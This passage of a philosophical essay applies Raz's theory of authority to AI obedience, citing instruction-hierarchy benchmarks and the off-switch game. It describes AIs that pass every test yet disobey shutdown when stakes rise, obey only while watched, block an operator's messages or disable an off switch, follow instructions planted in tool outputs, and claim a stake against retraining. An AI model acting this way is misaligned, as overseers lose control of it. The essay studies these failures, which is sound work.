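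Preemption is harder to defend in motivational terms. As Moore points out, counting a reason twice is only a worry when one is counting reasons to work out what is right, and that concerns reasons in the justificatory sense. Raz seems to have felt the difficulty, since he left open in his last paper on the subject, in 2021, whether exclusionary reasons best explain preemption.

Adams, in *In Defense of Exclusionary Reasons* (2021), instead explains exclusion by its justificatory role, appealing to the plurality of values and to the part that social roles and organizations play in our decisions. An example suggests how this could avoid Moore's objection. An examiner knows that a student will lose her scholarship unless she gets a higher mark. Her need is a good reason to help her, and it would justify lending her money. It is no less important when the examiner marks her work, but it has no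 bearing on what the mark ought to be.

Himma grants that exclusionary reasons are coherent but argues that nobody ever needs them. Considering an offer is itself an act, so Ann can weigh the ordinary reasons for and against considering it while she is exhausted, and decide not to. Jeremy can treat the order as a weighty first-order reason that gives way only in exceptional cases, such as when obeying would cause a gross injustice. Colin can treat his promise the same way. Each reaches the same decision by weighing reasons, so Raz's examples show only that one can think in terms of exclusion without being irrational. Himma concludes that if exclusionary reasons are never needed to decide what to do, they probably don't exist. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* concludes more mildly that exclusion has at most a much smaller role than its supporters suppose.

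Himma's argument succeeds for any one case, because some weight always gives the right answer. But it is harder to find one weight that works for several cases. Suppose that a larger simulation is worth 30, and that stopping a job would in some cases wipe a colleague's personal files, which is a reason of weight 10 not to stop it. The operator's authority covers the value of simulations but not the colleague's files. So the AI should stop the large simulation when its value is the only reason against stopping, but should keep even a worthless job running if stopping it would wipe the files. Since the electricity still adds 1 to the case for stopping, the order would have to weigh more than 29 to outweigh the simulation and less than 9 to be outweighed by the files, and no single weight meets both conditions. If the order instead excludes the simulation's value from consideration, its original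 weight of 5 gives the right answer in both cases.

Himma could reply that the order weighs more against some reasons than against others. But an order that weighs 30 against the value of a simulation and 5 against everything else is hard to distinguish from an exclusionary reason with a limited scope. He could better reply by rejecting these numbers and saying that matters outside the operator's authority always weigh more than matters within it. Weighing would then suffice without exclusionary reasons. But while a patient's life does seem to outweigh any matter within the operator's authority, a colleague's holiday photographs do not seem to.

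Kiesewetter (2024) defends weighing on more general grounds in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*. On what Kiesewetter calls the Balancing View, a person ought to do something if and only if the reasons for doing it outweigh the reasons for any alternative. Raz claimed in his early work that this is wrong when an exclusionary reason excludes the reasons that tip the balance. Kiesewetter replies that an exclusionary reason concerns only one's motives and implies nothing about what to do. Suppose the AI could leave the simulation running without being moved by its value, perhaps because it misread the job number. It would then respect the exclusionary reason and also do what the balance of 8 against 6 favours. Kiesewetter thinks it ought to do both, and Raz agrees in his 2021 paper that one should satisfy both reasons where one can.

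If the AI can continue only by acting on the excluded reason, that reason conflicts with the second-order reason not to act on it, and Kiesewetter says that the stronger of the two takes priority. It would be a kind of fetishism to suppose that the second-order reason must take priority just because it is second-order. He imagines that someone has promised you $100 if you do not act today for the sake of other people's welfare. You then pass a drowning child whom you can save only by acting for her sake. The money gives you a reason not to act on your reason to save her, but obviously you should save her.

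This shows that subtracting the 8 needs a justification beyond the definition of an exclusionary reason. Raz's defenders can appeal to his claim that an order excludes other reasons because the subject does better by following the order than by acting on its own view of those reasons. If that is true of the operator's orders, an AI that continues because of the 8 is relying on an assessment it has reason to distrust. The $100 gives nobody a reason to distrust their view that a drowning child needs help, so it doesn't justify excluding her welfare. The AI can't plan to disobey by accident, as in the case of the misread job number, so the possibility of a lucky mistake doesn't help it decide what to do.

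Kiesewetter also suggests that, within the Balancing View, a strong reason might preempt weaker ones by preventing them from adding up. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs, however many reasons there are to save the five, because the reason not to kill is stronger than each of them and stops them from combining. Suppose the 8 in favour of continuing consists of 3 for the work already done, 3 for a paper that depends on the results and 2 for a colleague who is waiting. The order, at 5, is stronger than each of these, so if it prevents them from combining, the AI should stop. But if the simulation gives the AI a single reason of weight 8, the order is weaker and cannot preempt it. An AI built on this model would defer when it has many small objections but not when it has a single large one, which is when its operator may most want it to defer.

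### Habits of obedience

Quigley agrees with Raz that nobody can deliberate about everything, but thinks that exclusion is the wrong remedy. In one case from Quigley (2023), *Against Deference to Authority*, a government responds to a pandemic by dividing its territory into districts and restricting travel between them. A woman lives at the edge of one district, and someone she loves is ill, without proper care, a few streets away in the next. The policy is sensible and she is no expert on pandemics. It still seems that she should go and help, and an order that excluded her reason for going would give the wrong result.

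According to Quigley, people need a habit of obeying instead. A habit is a trainable disposition that normally operates without thought, as when someone drives the same way to work every day. It comes with what philosophers of action call intervention control. If the driver hears about roadworks on the route, she starts to think and may then act on any reason. An exclusionary reason, by contrast, is supposed to restrict which reasons she acts on even while she deliberates.

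Quigley also uses habits to argue against Raz's view that an agent may idly think about excluded reasons. An employee has a sensible policy of not considering whether to leave work early. Over lunch he discusses the policy with a friend, takes today as an example, and realises that he has nothing left to do and has not left early for months. If the policy gives him an exclusionary reason, he has to stay to avoid the effort of a deliberation he has already completed. If the policy is merely a habit, he can go home.

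Raz anticipated part of this. In *The Morality of Freedom* he distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which is a fraction, and gets a whole number, the mistake is clear even if it is tiny. But a sum can be off by thousands and no one can tell without redoing it. Raz can therefore let people disregard clearly mistaken directives, because they can see the mistake without going over the authority's reasoning. Quigley answers that many directives are merely suspicious, not obviously wrong but odd enough to deserve some thought.

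This is a serious weakness in the habit account when it is applied to an AI. An order to stop a faultless simulation six hours before it finishes is just what would interrupt a habit. The AI would start to deliberate with every reason available, find that the reasons to continue outweigh the reasons to stop by 8 to 6, and continue, so it would obey only the orders that raised no question. Raz argued that people who give an authority's view some extra weight, say 20 per cent, and then decide for themselves will go wrong as often as before in the cases where they still disagree with the authority. Quigley replies that in some of these cases they have special information that the authority lacks, like the woman who lives a few streets from her sick relative. The cluster AI, which has read the logs, might say the same, but whether it would be right depends on how its judgment compares with the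 operator's. Habits may well be the better policy for a citizen with good sense and a reasonable state, but they give much less assurance to someone who wants an AI to defer because nobody yet knows how good its sense is.

### Weight and exclusion in a designed agent

A developer who wants an AI to treat orders as exclusionary has to find out whether it does. Suppose training has instead produced an AI that weighs everything but gives the operator's order a weight of 1,000. When ordered to, it would stop a simulation worth 8 or one worth 800, just as an AI that excluded the value of simulations would. The two behave differently only when a simulation is worth more than 1,001. If the developer never tests one that valuable, the AI will seem to exclude the simulation's value even though it is still weighing it.

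Tests involving reasons outside the order's scope would distinguish this AI from one with the right exclusion. If the patient were in danger, this AI would still stop the simulation, because 1,001 is more than 20, whereas the other would continue. But a subtler design would pass these tests. It leaves the order at 5 and the patient at 20, and reduces only the reasons that the order is meant to exclude, to 0.005 of their weight. It therefore continues when the patient is in danger. When nothing else favours continuing, it stops a simulation worth 8, which counts for 0.04, and one worth 1,000, which counts for 5. But it lets a simulation worth 1,300 run, because that counts for 6.5, which is more than the 6 in favour of stopping.

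No finite set of tests can rule out every AI of this kind. Let v be the total weight of the reasons to continue that the order should exclude, u the weight of the reasons to continue that it should not exclude, and d the discount. Then

an excluding AI stops when u < 6, and a discounting AI stops when u + dv < 6.

Any finite set of tests has a largest value of v, which we can call V. The tests in which the excluding AI stops also have a smallest difference between u and 6, which we can call g. If d is less than g/V, both AIs do the same thing in every test. But they will differ on any later job for which u is below 6 and v is greater than (6 − u)/d.

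The difference may never matter. If no job on the cluster could be worth more than 1,000, an AI that discounts at 0.005 will obey as reliably as one that excludes, at least when no other reason favours continuing. Developers can also look for evidence in the AI's internal workings, though it may be hard to find. The difference matters if a discounting AI later faces much higher stakes than its developers could test, for instance an order to shut down when it has come to regard its work as enormously important. It would then disobey for the first time when it believed it had the most to lose.

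Some people might want an AI to disobey an order to destroy its work if the work is valuable enough. Moore holds that even strict moral rules give way when enough is at stake, and an AI that truly excluded the value of its work from its reasoning would destroy work of any value on one mistaken order. Giving the order a finite weight limits that loss, because the AI would disobey once the value of the work exceeded that weight. But the AI would rely on its own estimate of that value, so an AI with a badly mistaken goal could disobey even when the work was worth very little to anyone else.

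## Whether an AI's instruction-following fits the model

Suppose the cluster AI stops the simulation as soon as the operator orders it to. This is compatible with three claims. The order may be a content-independent reason for the AI to stop. The AI may represent it as one, meaning that something in its internal workings registers who gave the order and makes it comply because of that. Or the AI may merely behave as if the order were such a reason. The first two can each be true without the other. A soldier who obeys an impostor represents the order as a reason when it isn't one, and a child who didn't hear her parent tell her to go to bed may have a reason to go that she doesn't represent. File-permission software deletes whatever its account holder names and refuses everyone else, but nobody thinks it has reasons.

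### Whether an AI can have a reason to obey

Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, holds that authority can exist only between beings that can communicate and are aware of themselves and of others. Dogs meet these conditions, but boxes do not. Both parties must also be rationally competent. For Himma, a rational agent must not only draw good inferences but also feel that some states of affairs are more desirable than others, and care enough about something to act for its sake. A being without such feelings can "do no more than mimic" one that has them.

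Himma also thinks authority must work through the subject's deliberation. If someone implanted a chip in your brain and moved your limbs by uttering imperatives, she would not be exercising authority over you. He compares her imperatives to commands typed into a computer.

The comparison fits a signal that kills a process. It fits less well when a language model reads the order, checks it against its other instructions, writes down an objection and then stops. In that case, the order works through whatever process selects the AI's actions. The requirement of feeling is harder to meet, since nobody knows how to establish that such a system feels anything. But Himma says he is analysing how people use the word "authority", and he accepts that this usage could change. His argument gives a good reason not to say the operator has authority over the AI in the ordinary sense, though it doesn't show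 that her order has no bearing on what the AI should do.

Himma also claims that an order is authoritative only if a threat backs it. He thinks self-interest is the only motive an authority can count on in every human subject. This claim would make authority a poor model for designers, because an AI that stopped the simulation only to avoid retraining would have no motive to stop it when it expected nobody to notice.

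One might instead say that the reason belongs to someone other than the AI. Fire doors should close when the alarm sounds because this protects the occupants, but the doors themselves have no reason to close. Similarly, "the AI should stop" could mean that the laboratory has reason to make it stop. We could then call the AI's design good or bad, but this isn't obviously enough for Raz, who judges an authority by how well it serves the reasons that apply to its subject.

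### Whether the right behaviour is enough for safety

Behaving as if an order were a reason takes more than a clean record of compliance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the literature on human control of machines, on which a system tracks a reason if and only if changing the reason would change what the system does. The cluster AI therefore tracks the operator's order only if it would have started a backup had the operator ordered one, and would have carried on had a visitor called out the order to stop. Baum and colleagues note that the definition does not settle whose reasons a system ought to track.

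If an AI would follow its operator's orders in every situation it will ever meet, the laboratory gets the same obedience whether or not the AI has a genuine reason to obey. Bad orders could do harm in either case. But nobody can observe every situation, and a record of perfect obedience is also consistent with an AI that obeys whoever wrote last, or one that obeys only while it expects an inspection. This is why it matters whether the AI represents orders as reasons. If developers found an internal state that indicated the operator had ordered something, regardless of what she had ordered, and showed that compliance depended on that state, they would have some reason to expect obedience to orders they had never tested.

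### Orders as triggers

When a grocer raises the price of milk, she gives you a reason to buy less of it, but only because you already had a reason to save money. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch (2011) calls this triggering. The grocer changes an ordinary fact, the price, and your existing reason now applies to milk. Requests seem to do more than trigger reasons. If Enoch asks you to read his mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest you, you now have a reason to read it, which his request seems to have created.

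Enoch argues that a request also triggers a reason, though in a special way. You would have had no reason to read the draft if he had only exclaimed that it was really cool, and perhaps none if a stranger had asked, so something must explain why his request gives you one. One possibility is that having the reason just consists in being asked, as some theologians think having an obligation consists in being commanded by God. Enoch finds this unbelievable for requests. The other possibility he can think of is that you already had a conditional reason to read the draft if he asked. The request differs from the price of milk because Enoch, like Hart's commander, intends your recognition of his intention to play a part in your reasoning.

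An order to the cluster AI would then work like the minor premise of a syllogism. The major premise, already in place, is that the AI should do whatever the operator orders within her remit. The order adds that she has ordered a stop. On Enoch's account, her attempt succeeds only if the AI recognises her intention and lets it play the intended part in its reasoning, and only if there really is a standing reason to do as she says. Training might secure the recognition, but it can't create the standing reason, just as a tyrant can't make his decrees binding by what he has schools teach. Enoch suggests that Raz's theory of legitimate authority belongs here, as an account of which standing reasons there are.

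Enoch borrows a case that is a problem for the parent-and-stranger test. A brutal dictator's young son orders you to do something, and his father will hurt innocent people if you refuse. You have a strong reason to comply, but it is your ordinary reason to prevent disasters, not a standing reason to do as the boy says. Yet within limits you would have had the same reason whatever he ordered, and none if another child had given the order. An AI that obeyed the operator only because she could have it retrained would likewise follow her various orders and ignore those of visitors. The test can therefore show that compliance depends on the source, but not that the AI treats the source as an authority. To show that, one would also have to see what the AI does when it has good evidence that disobedience will have no bad consequences for it.

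Enoch also notes that the conditional can be read in two ways:

Wide scope: the AI has a reason to (stop if the operator orders it to).

Narrow scope: if the operator orders the AI to stop, it has a reason to stop.

The difference between wide-scope and narrow-scope reasons matters for corrigibility. A wide-scope reason is a reason to make a conditional true, and a conditional is true whenever its if-clause is false. Someone with a wide-scope reason to read a draft if asked can therefore satisfy it by avoiding the author. Likewise, an AI could satisfy a wide-scope reason to obey by blocking the operator's messages. On the narrow-scope reading, the AI has no reason to obey until the order arrives, so nothing yet counts against blocking it. Either way, the rule "if the operator orders it, do it" needs a second rule that protects the operator's ability to give orders. Soares and colleagues make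 this a separate requirement.

### Where an AI's standing conditional comes from

Your standing reason to read a colleague's draft presumably comes from your relationship with him, whereas an AI's disposition to obey comes from developers, who choose a rule and try to train the AI to follow it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. In the September 2025 version, root rules come first, and nobody who uses the model can override them. System messages come next, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, the user's instructions, and a set of default guidelines. Text in tool outputs, attached files and quotations has no authority by default, so the model should treat an order inside a retrieved document as information.

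Most of this ranking is based on an instruction's source, but the root rules mostly prohibit certain content. A developer can't authorise the model to help cause a catastrophe, even when the instruction clearly comes from her. Adams's account allows this kind of limit on an authority's scope, though some orders will be close to the boundary.

Training may teach a model a different rule from the one its developers wrote. Developers can use other models to judge which replies are better, and *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that such judges often get the ranking backwards. When a system prompt and a user's prompt conflicted, the judges tended to prefer replies that obeyed the user. On examples from an older collection with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A model trained on their judgments could learn to do whatever the user orders, even if the developers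 had written the opposite rule.

### The same words from different sources

One could test the example of the parent and the stranger on an AI by putting the sentence "Stop the simulation" in the developer's instructions, then in the user's message, then in a document the AI retrieves, and checking in which cases it stops.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, ran an experiment of this kind on 14 models with openly available weights, most with step-by-step thinking both off and on, for a total of 26 combinations and nearly 1.9 million scored replies. Each of their 1,080 scenarios contains up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In one, the operator's policy specifies camelCase for field names, while a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different style. Across the main trials, each option appeared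 equally often in each source, so a model's tendency to use camelCase couldn't determine the result. The usual ranking, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, but Qwen3-8B followed the tool result in the field-name scenario.

The models often responded to a line's position instead of its source. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either. When the lines came in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63 per cent. When an operator's line came first, in the system message, every Qwen model followed the later line in most conflicts, and Qwen3-8B with thinking off followed the operator's line only 7 per cent of the time. OpenAI had trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages over developer messages and developer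 messages over user messages, and they followed the operator in most cases where they acted at all.

Laddha and colleagues point out that a source combines a position, a channel and a label. They therefore also sent the operator's text as a user message with the label still attached. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the AI followed this labelled copy, sent first, more often than the same text sent first through the real system channel. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in all 26 combinations. An AI that defers to the source should not favour the labelled copy, because anyone who can write to the AI can write a label.

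*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on eight models, using 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in JSON or in plain prose. It measured how often a model followed the system's constraint over the user's, then subtracted how often the model followed that same constraint when it came first in a single user message containing both. A positive difference suggests that the system channel carries authority. The difference was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B and +0.20 for gpt-oss-20b, close to zero for two models, and negative for three, including Llama-3.1-8B at −0.29. All eight models followed each constraint at least 94 per cent of the time when nothing opposed it, so they were able to follow the system's constraints.

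Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the models with negative scores "anti-hierarchy", but some of the −0.29 may measure a lost position advantage rather than resistance to the system. In the comparison condition, the constraint is the first line of a message, which the position effects found by Laddha and colleagues suggest is an advantage. The constraint loses that advantage when it moves to a message of its own. This makes the positive scores more impressive, because the system channel had to make up for the loss.

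*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested both direct conflicts between system and user and conflicts in which a tool's output contradicted the user. Models that reliably followed the system in the direct conflicts could still follow the instruction in the tool output. In the laboratory, such an AI would refuse a visitor who asked it to stop the simulation, then stop it because a retrieved file contained the same words.

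### Different words from the same source

The second half of the experiment keeps the source and changes the order. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses this type of design on small models. It keeps the question and the required answer format the same and changes only the opening instruction, from three standard versions to three non-standard ones. Any difference in a model's behaviour must then come from the instruction.

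But an AI that gives every order the same weight, and balances that weight against the merits, will still disobey when the reasons against are strong enough, so a difference in behaviour doesn't show that the order's weight has changed. To isolate that weight, an experimenter needs actions that are equally good on their merits. This favours apparently trivial tests about JSON and camelCase, but they reveal little about what the AI would do when obeying had serious drawbacks.

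Even on these trivial matters, content made a large difference. Balp-Straffon and colleagues swapped the two constraints in each pair, so that the system sometimes asked for JSON and the user for prose, and sometimes the reverse. If only the source mattered, knowing the constraints would not help predict the winner. But for Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier that knew only the type of constraint, the direction of the swap and the style of wording on each side predicted the winner with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers attribute this mainly to the type of constraint. Perhaps some formats are easier or more natural for the model, so the merits were not quite equal in its case, but a model that let the source decide would still not behave this way.

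Changing the language of an order is another test, because who gave the order and what it requires stay the same. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) contains 78,894 test cases in which the competing instructions appear in six languages while the task and the conflict stay the same. If a model's deference changes with the language, the model is responding to something besides who gave the order.

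### What shows inside the model

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether the outcome of the conflict could be predicted from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt. Using activations from just before the reply began, a linear classifier predicted whether the model would follow the system or the user with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.80 using the constraint and the wording alone. The classifier did comparably well on two other models, including gpt-oss-20b, which usually respects the hierarchy.

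This does not show that the model represents the system's order as a reason. As the researchers say, a model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must encode the difference somewhere, but that encoding could record which side the model follows without recording why. A representation of the order as a reason would encode that the system gave the order, stay the same whatever the order was, and cause the model to comply.

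Their attempt to change which instruction the model followed is more relevant here. They worked out a direction in the activations for each of four conflicts, averaged the four, and added the average to the activations while the model wrote. The share of coherent replies that followed the system instruction rose from 13 to 53 per cent. The average worked better than any single direction at the same strength, which suggests that the four conflicts have something in common. But the effect depended on content. When the system instruction specified one of the two output formats, 85 per cent of replies complied, and when it specified the other, almost none did. The same happened with past and present tense. So this one model may have a partly general mechanism for favouring system instructions across four minor conflicts, but there is no evidence yet of a representation that doesn't depend on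 what the instruction says.

The models also rarely mention that their instructions conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.92 per cent of the replies that resolved a conflict between two sources. A child whose parents give incompatible orders usually points this out. But a model might detect a conflict without mentioning it, and a search for phrases will miss some cases.

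### Corrigibility as the only target

Most developers want an AI to defer and to pursue other goals as well. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) instead proposes models whose one overriding goal is to empower a designated principal to guide, correct and control them. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. In one of its examples, the principal asks for pictures of cats. The pictures add nothing to the principal's power, but the agent draws them because the principal corrects it partly by giving commands, and ignoring even one command would weaken that means of correction. The agent would have the same reason to draw dogs if the principal asked for them.

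Other examples involve orders with objectionable content. The principal asks for a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history. Or the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the usable cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms, whose proposal takes source-based deference as far as almost any, count both agents as failing because each served something other than the principal's control.

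Content matters even here, though. Before it draws, the agent checks that drawing is unlikely to have nasty side effects. And if the principal says "Ignore everything I tell you after today," an agent that obeys gives up the principal's future control to follow one order, so the goal of empowering the principal seems to be a reason not to obey. Potham and Harms also want technical limits on certain harmful actions "regardless of principal commands". They list these limits among the safeguards that people should provide, not as part of the agent's goal, so an agent that cares only about its principal's control might have a motive to help the principal remove them.

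Source-based deference was attractive because it seemed to let an AI defer while its other goals remained open. The proposal also gives up this neutrality. Potham and Harms replace those other goals with deference itself, so the agent needs a determinate goal after all, and this requires a determinate idea of what it means to empower a principal.

### Who ordered what

The rule "if she orders it, do it" may leave unclear who "she" is, what counts as an order, and what counts as doing it.

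Whether a piece of text is an order can depend on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an assistant whose system prompt forbids it to share project details outside the organisation. An email asking for those details may be just data for the assistant to process. But if the user tells the assistant to respond to emails, the same email carries an implied directive to do what the sender asks, which conflicts with the system prompt. The assistant couldn't do this job if it always ignored outside text, but it would leak project details if it always obeyed it.

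What counts as compliance can be just as unclear. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The order doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether it must report back, or whether it may hire others. The user may never have thought about some of these matters, in which case there may be no fact about what she ordered for the agent to discover.

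The principal's identity is uncertain when an order passes through several intermediaries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five layers, from the human user and the organisation that deploys the agent down to a planning agent, its sub-agents and the tools they call. Suppose a scheduling agent tells the cluster AI to stop the simulation because the operator wants it stopped. The scheduling agent's credentials may prove which agent it is, but as Surapani and colleagues stress, they don't prove that the operator delegated this decision to it.

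There is at least a fact about whether she did. But if the laboratory has put both the night operator and the project leader in charge of the cluster, and has never decided whose orders take priority, there may be no fact about which of them the AI should obey when they disagree. Better authentication won't help, because the AI already knows who gave each order.

Some terms need more precise definitions than others. If the AI can't tell whether "stop" means saving the simulation's state first, it can ask the operator, and her answer fixes what she wants even if she had no view before. But it can't settle who its principal is by asking, because rival claimants might well each name themselves. So a designer can leave "compliance" fairly vague, provided the AI asks when it matters, but has to settle in advance who the principal is, or at least who decides if that is disputed.

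Precision alone isn't enough either. When messages conflict, the Qwen 3 models that Laddha and colleagues tested come close to following a definite rule of obeying the last one. With thinking off, Qwen3-14B did so 89 per cent of the time when the user, a tool result and a saved note competed in different orders. That rule is easy to apply and leaves little unsettled, but it doesn't refer to a principal.

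## Raz's service conception and when deference helps

A rule can specify exactly who an AI's principal is even when the AI has no reason to obey that person. The laboratory might put a trainee in sole charge of the cluster, with a password nobody could steal, and her orders might still be worse than what the AI would have done alone. Raz's theory explains what would give the AI a reason to obey her. He calls it the service conception because it holds that authorities serve the people they direct by helping them do what they already have reason to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz admits that the account relies on very few ideas and may look too thin.

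### The three conditions

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions in Raz's work: the dependence thesis, the normal justification thesis and the independence condition.

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects independently and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances. An operator meets this standard if she stops a simulation because the processors are overheating, but not if she stops it because she dislikes the climate team. The reasons need not concern the subject's own interests. A soldier has reason to protect other people, and his commander serves him, in Raz's sense, by directing him well in doing so.

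McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz's normal justification thesis, which sets out when directives bind. The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the subject will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz counts only reasons "other than the alleged authoritative directives", meaning the baseline reasons that applied before anyone issued a directive. Otherwise any order would help to justify itself, since a subject who counted the order among his reasons would always do better on that count by obeying.

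Raz later distinguished conforming to a reason from complying with it. As Kirby explains, you conform to a reason if you act consistently with it, and you comply with it only if you also understand it and act because of it. Authority has to produce conformity. If the AI stops an overheating job because the operator told it to, it conforms to the reason the heat provides, even if it knows nothing about the heat.

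The independence condition limits authority to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without an authority. So meeting the normal justification thesis is not sufficient for authority.

Preemption follows fairly naturally. Suppose the operator has weighed the electricity and the value of the job, as the dependence thesis requires, and the AI does better by following her than by weighing them itself. If the AI weighs them again and acts on the result, it loses the benefit of following her. But the argument has a gap, because the normal justification thesis only compares following the authority with ignoring her. A subject can also treat her order as evidence and combine it with whatever else it knows, and the three conditions don't rule out that this would be better than either.

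### Piecemeal authority and binding mistakes

Someone who meets these conditions on one matter may fail them on another, so Raz thinks authority is piecemeal. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, though her neighbours are. The operator might have authority over which project gets the processors tonight, because she knows what the laboratory has promised to whom. She might have none over whether a disk error has corrupted a file, which the AI can check and she can't. Her authority over a scheduling system installed yesterday might not extend to one that has run the cluster for years.

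Institutions rarely claim authority in such small pieces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks states claim that their laws preempt every reason that applies to a citizen, unless the law itself makes an exception. On the service conception, most states claim more authority than they have. Giving an operator's account unlimited permissions similarly treats her authority as unlimited.

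Piecemeal authority might seem to leave the operator with no authority at all. If she has none where she does worse than the AI, why should the AI follow her when she is wrong?

Suppose that she is right about 95 of every 100 scheduling decisions and the AI about 80, that each decision has only two options, and that their mistakes are independent. They will both be right 76 times and both wrong once. They will disagree the other 23 times, and she will be right in 19 of those cases and the AI in 4. In all 23, her directive seems mistaken to the AI, and it can't tell which 4 actually are. If it disobeys in all of them, it gains 4 correct decisions and loses 19. It has to obey in the 4 to get the benefit of the 19, so a directive can bind even when it is mistaken.

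If the AI could tell the 4 from the 19, her authority would not cover the 4. But it would need some feature it could recognise without redoing the whole decision, such as the fact that the dispute is about a corrupted file. "The cases in which she is wrong" doesn't work as a boundary, because the AI can find those cases only by deciding each one on its merits, and it gets 20 in 100 wrong when it does that.

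### Whether an AI has a reason to decide for itself

People have reason to choose their own spouses, even if their parents would choose better. The independence condition exists for matters like this. Kirby traces it to the value that Raz calls autonomy. Autonomous people partly create their own moral world, because by deciding for themselves they take on projects, commitments and relationships that give them further reasons. Other reasons can outweigh this value, unlike the duty of autonomy that Wolff thought incompatible with all obedience.

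Overnight scheduling is not such a matter, even for a human technician. If an AI has this kind of reason at all, it presumably applies to matters concerning the AI itself, such as whether to let the laboratory retrain it. But Raz values autonomy as an aspect of a good life, so an AI has reason to decide for itself only if it has a life that can go well or badly for it. Nobody knows whether any AI does. If none does, the independence condition is always met for AIs, and the case for an AI's deference depends on the other conditions.

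If some AI does have such a life, indeterminate goals make the case harder. A young person's goals are often open too, and she settles them largely by deciding things for herself. An AI with open goals might then have more reason to decide for itself than one with fixed goals, since deciding is how it would come to have projects of its own. Developers would have a strong reason against this, because they don't want it to settle its goals in a way they can't predict. But the independence condition concerns the subject's reasons, which could conflict with the developers'.

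The need for practice is a different kind of reason to decide for oneself. A trainee doctor who always defers never learns to diagnose. This reason doesn't fall under the independence condition, because practice helps her conform better to reason later, and the normal justification thesis can already account for that benefit. An AI that doesn't learn from its decisions doesn't have this reason to decide for itself.

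### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises a comparison much like Raz's. A robot that wants to maximise a human's utility is considering an act worth U to her. It doesn't know U but has a probability distribution over it. It can bypass her and act at once, for example by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

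If she knows U and is rational, she lets the robot act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore produces whichever of U and 0 is larger. The best that the robot can do without her is to act if the average value of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise. And

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, even if it is almost sure that the act is good, because there is still a small chance that she will prevent a loss, and she will never prevent a gain.

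The robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which could also switch it off, because a random interruption is as likely to stop a good act as a bad one. The robot does better by waiting for the human because her decision depends on U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that decision to free information. In Raz's terms, the robot conforms better to its reasons by following her than by acting alone. In the game, however, the robot's reasons are her preferences by stipulation, while Raz asks which reasons apply to the subject itself.

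The result depends on her being rational. If the robot is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from her, and waiting is optimal only if she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

To cover the cases in between, they model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the robot act with probability

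π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows she comes closer to tossing a coin. If the robot's beliefs about U form a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then waiting is better than the robot's best alternative by

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her permission becomes more likely as the act gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting helps the robot to the extent that it is uncertain and she is sensitive to value, and hurts it to the extent that it has good grounds for its guess and she is likely to overrule it.

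Making the robot as uncertain as possible would preserve the off switch but leave the robot of little use. In the simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. A given increase in its willingness to wait reduced the value it produced by more when it had more acts to choose between.

### When the principal makes mistakes

A simpler model shows how accurate the principal has to be for deference to help. Suppose the cluster AI is about to delete some old files to make room for new results. With probability 0.8 nobody needs the files, and deleting them gains 10. If someone does need them, deleting them loses 20. If the AI asks the operator, she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not anyone needs the files.

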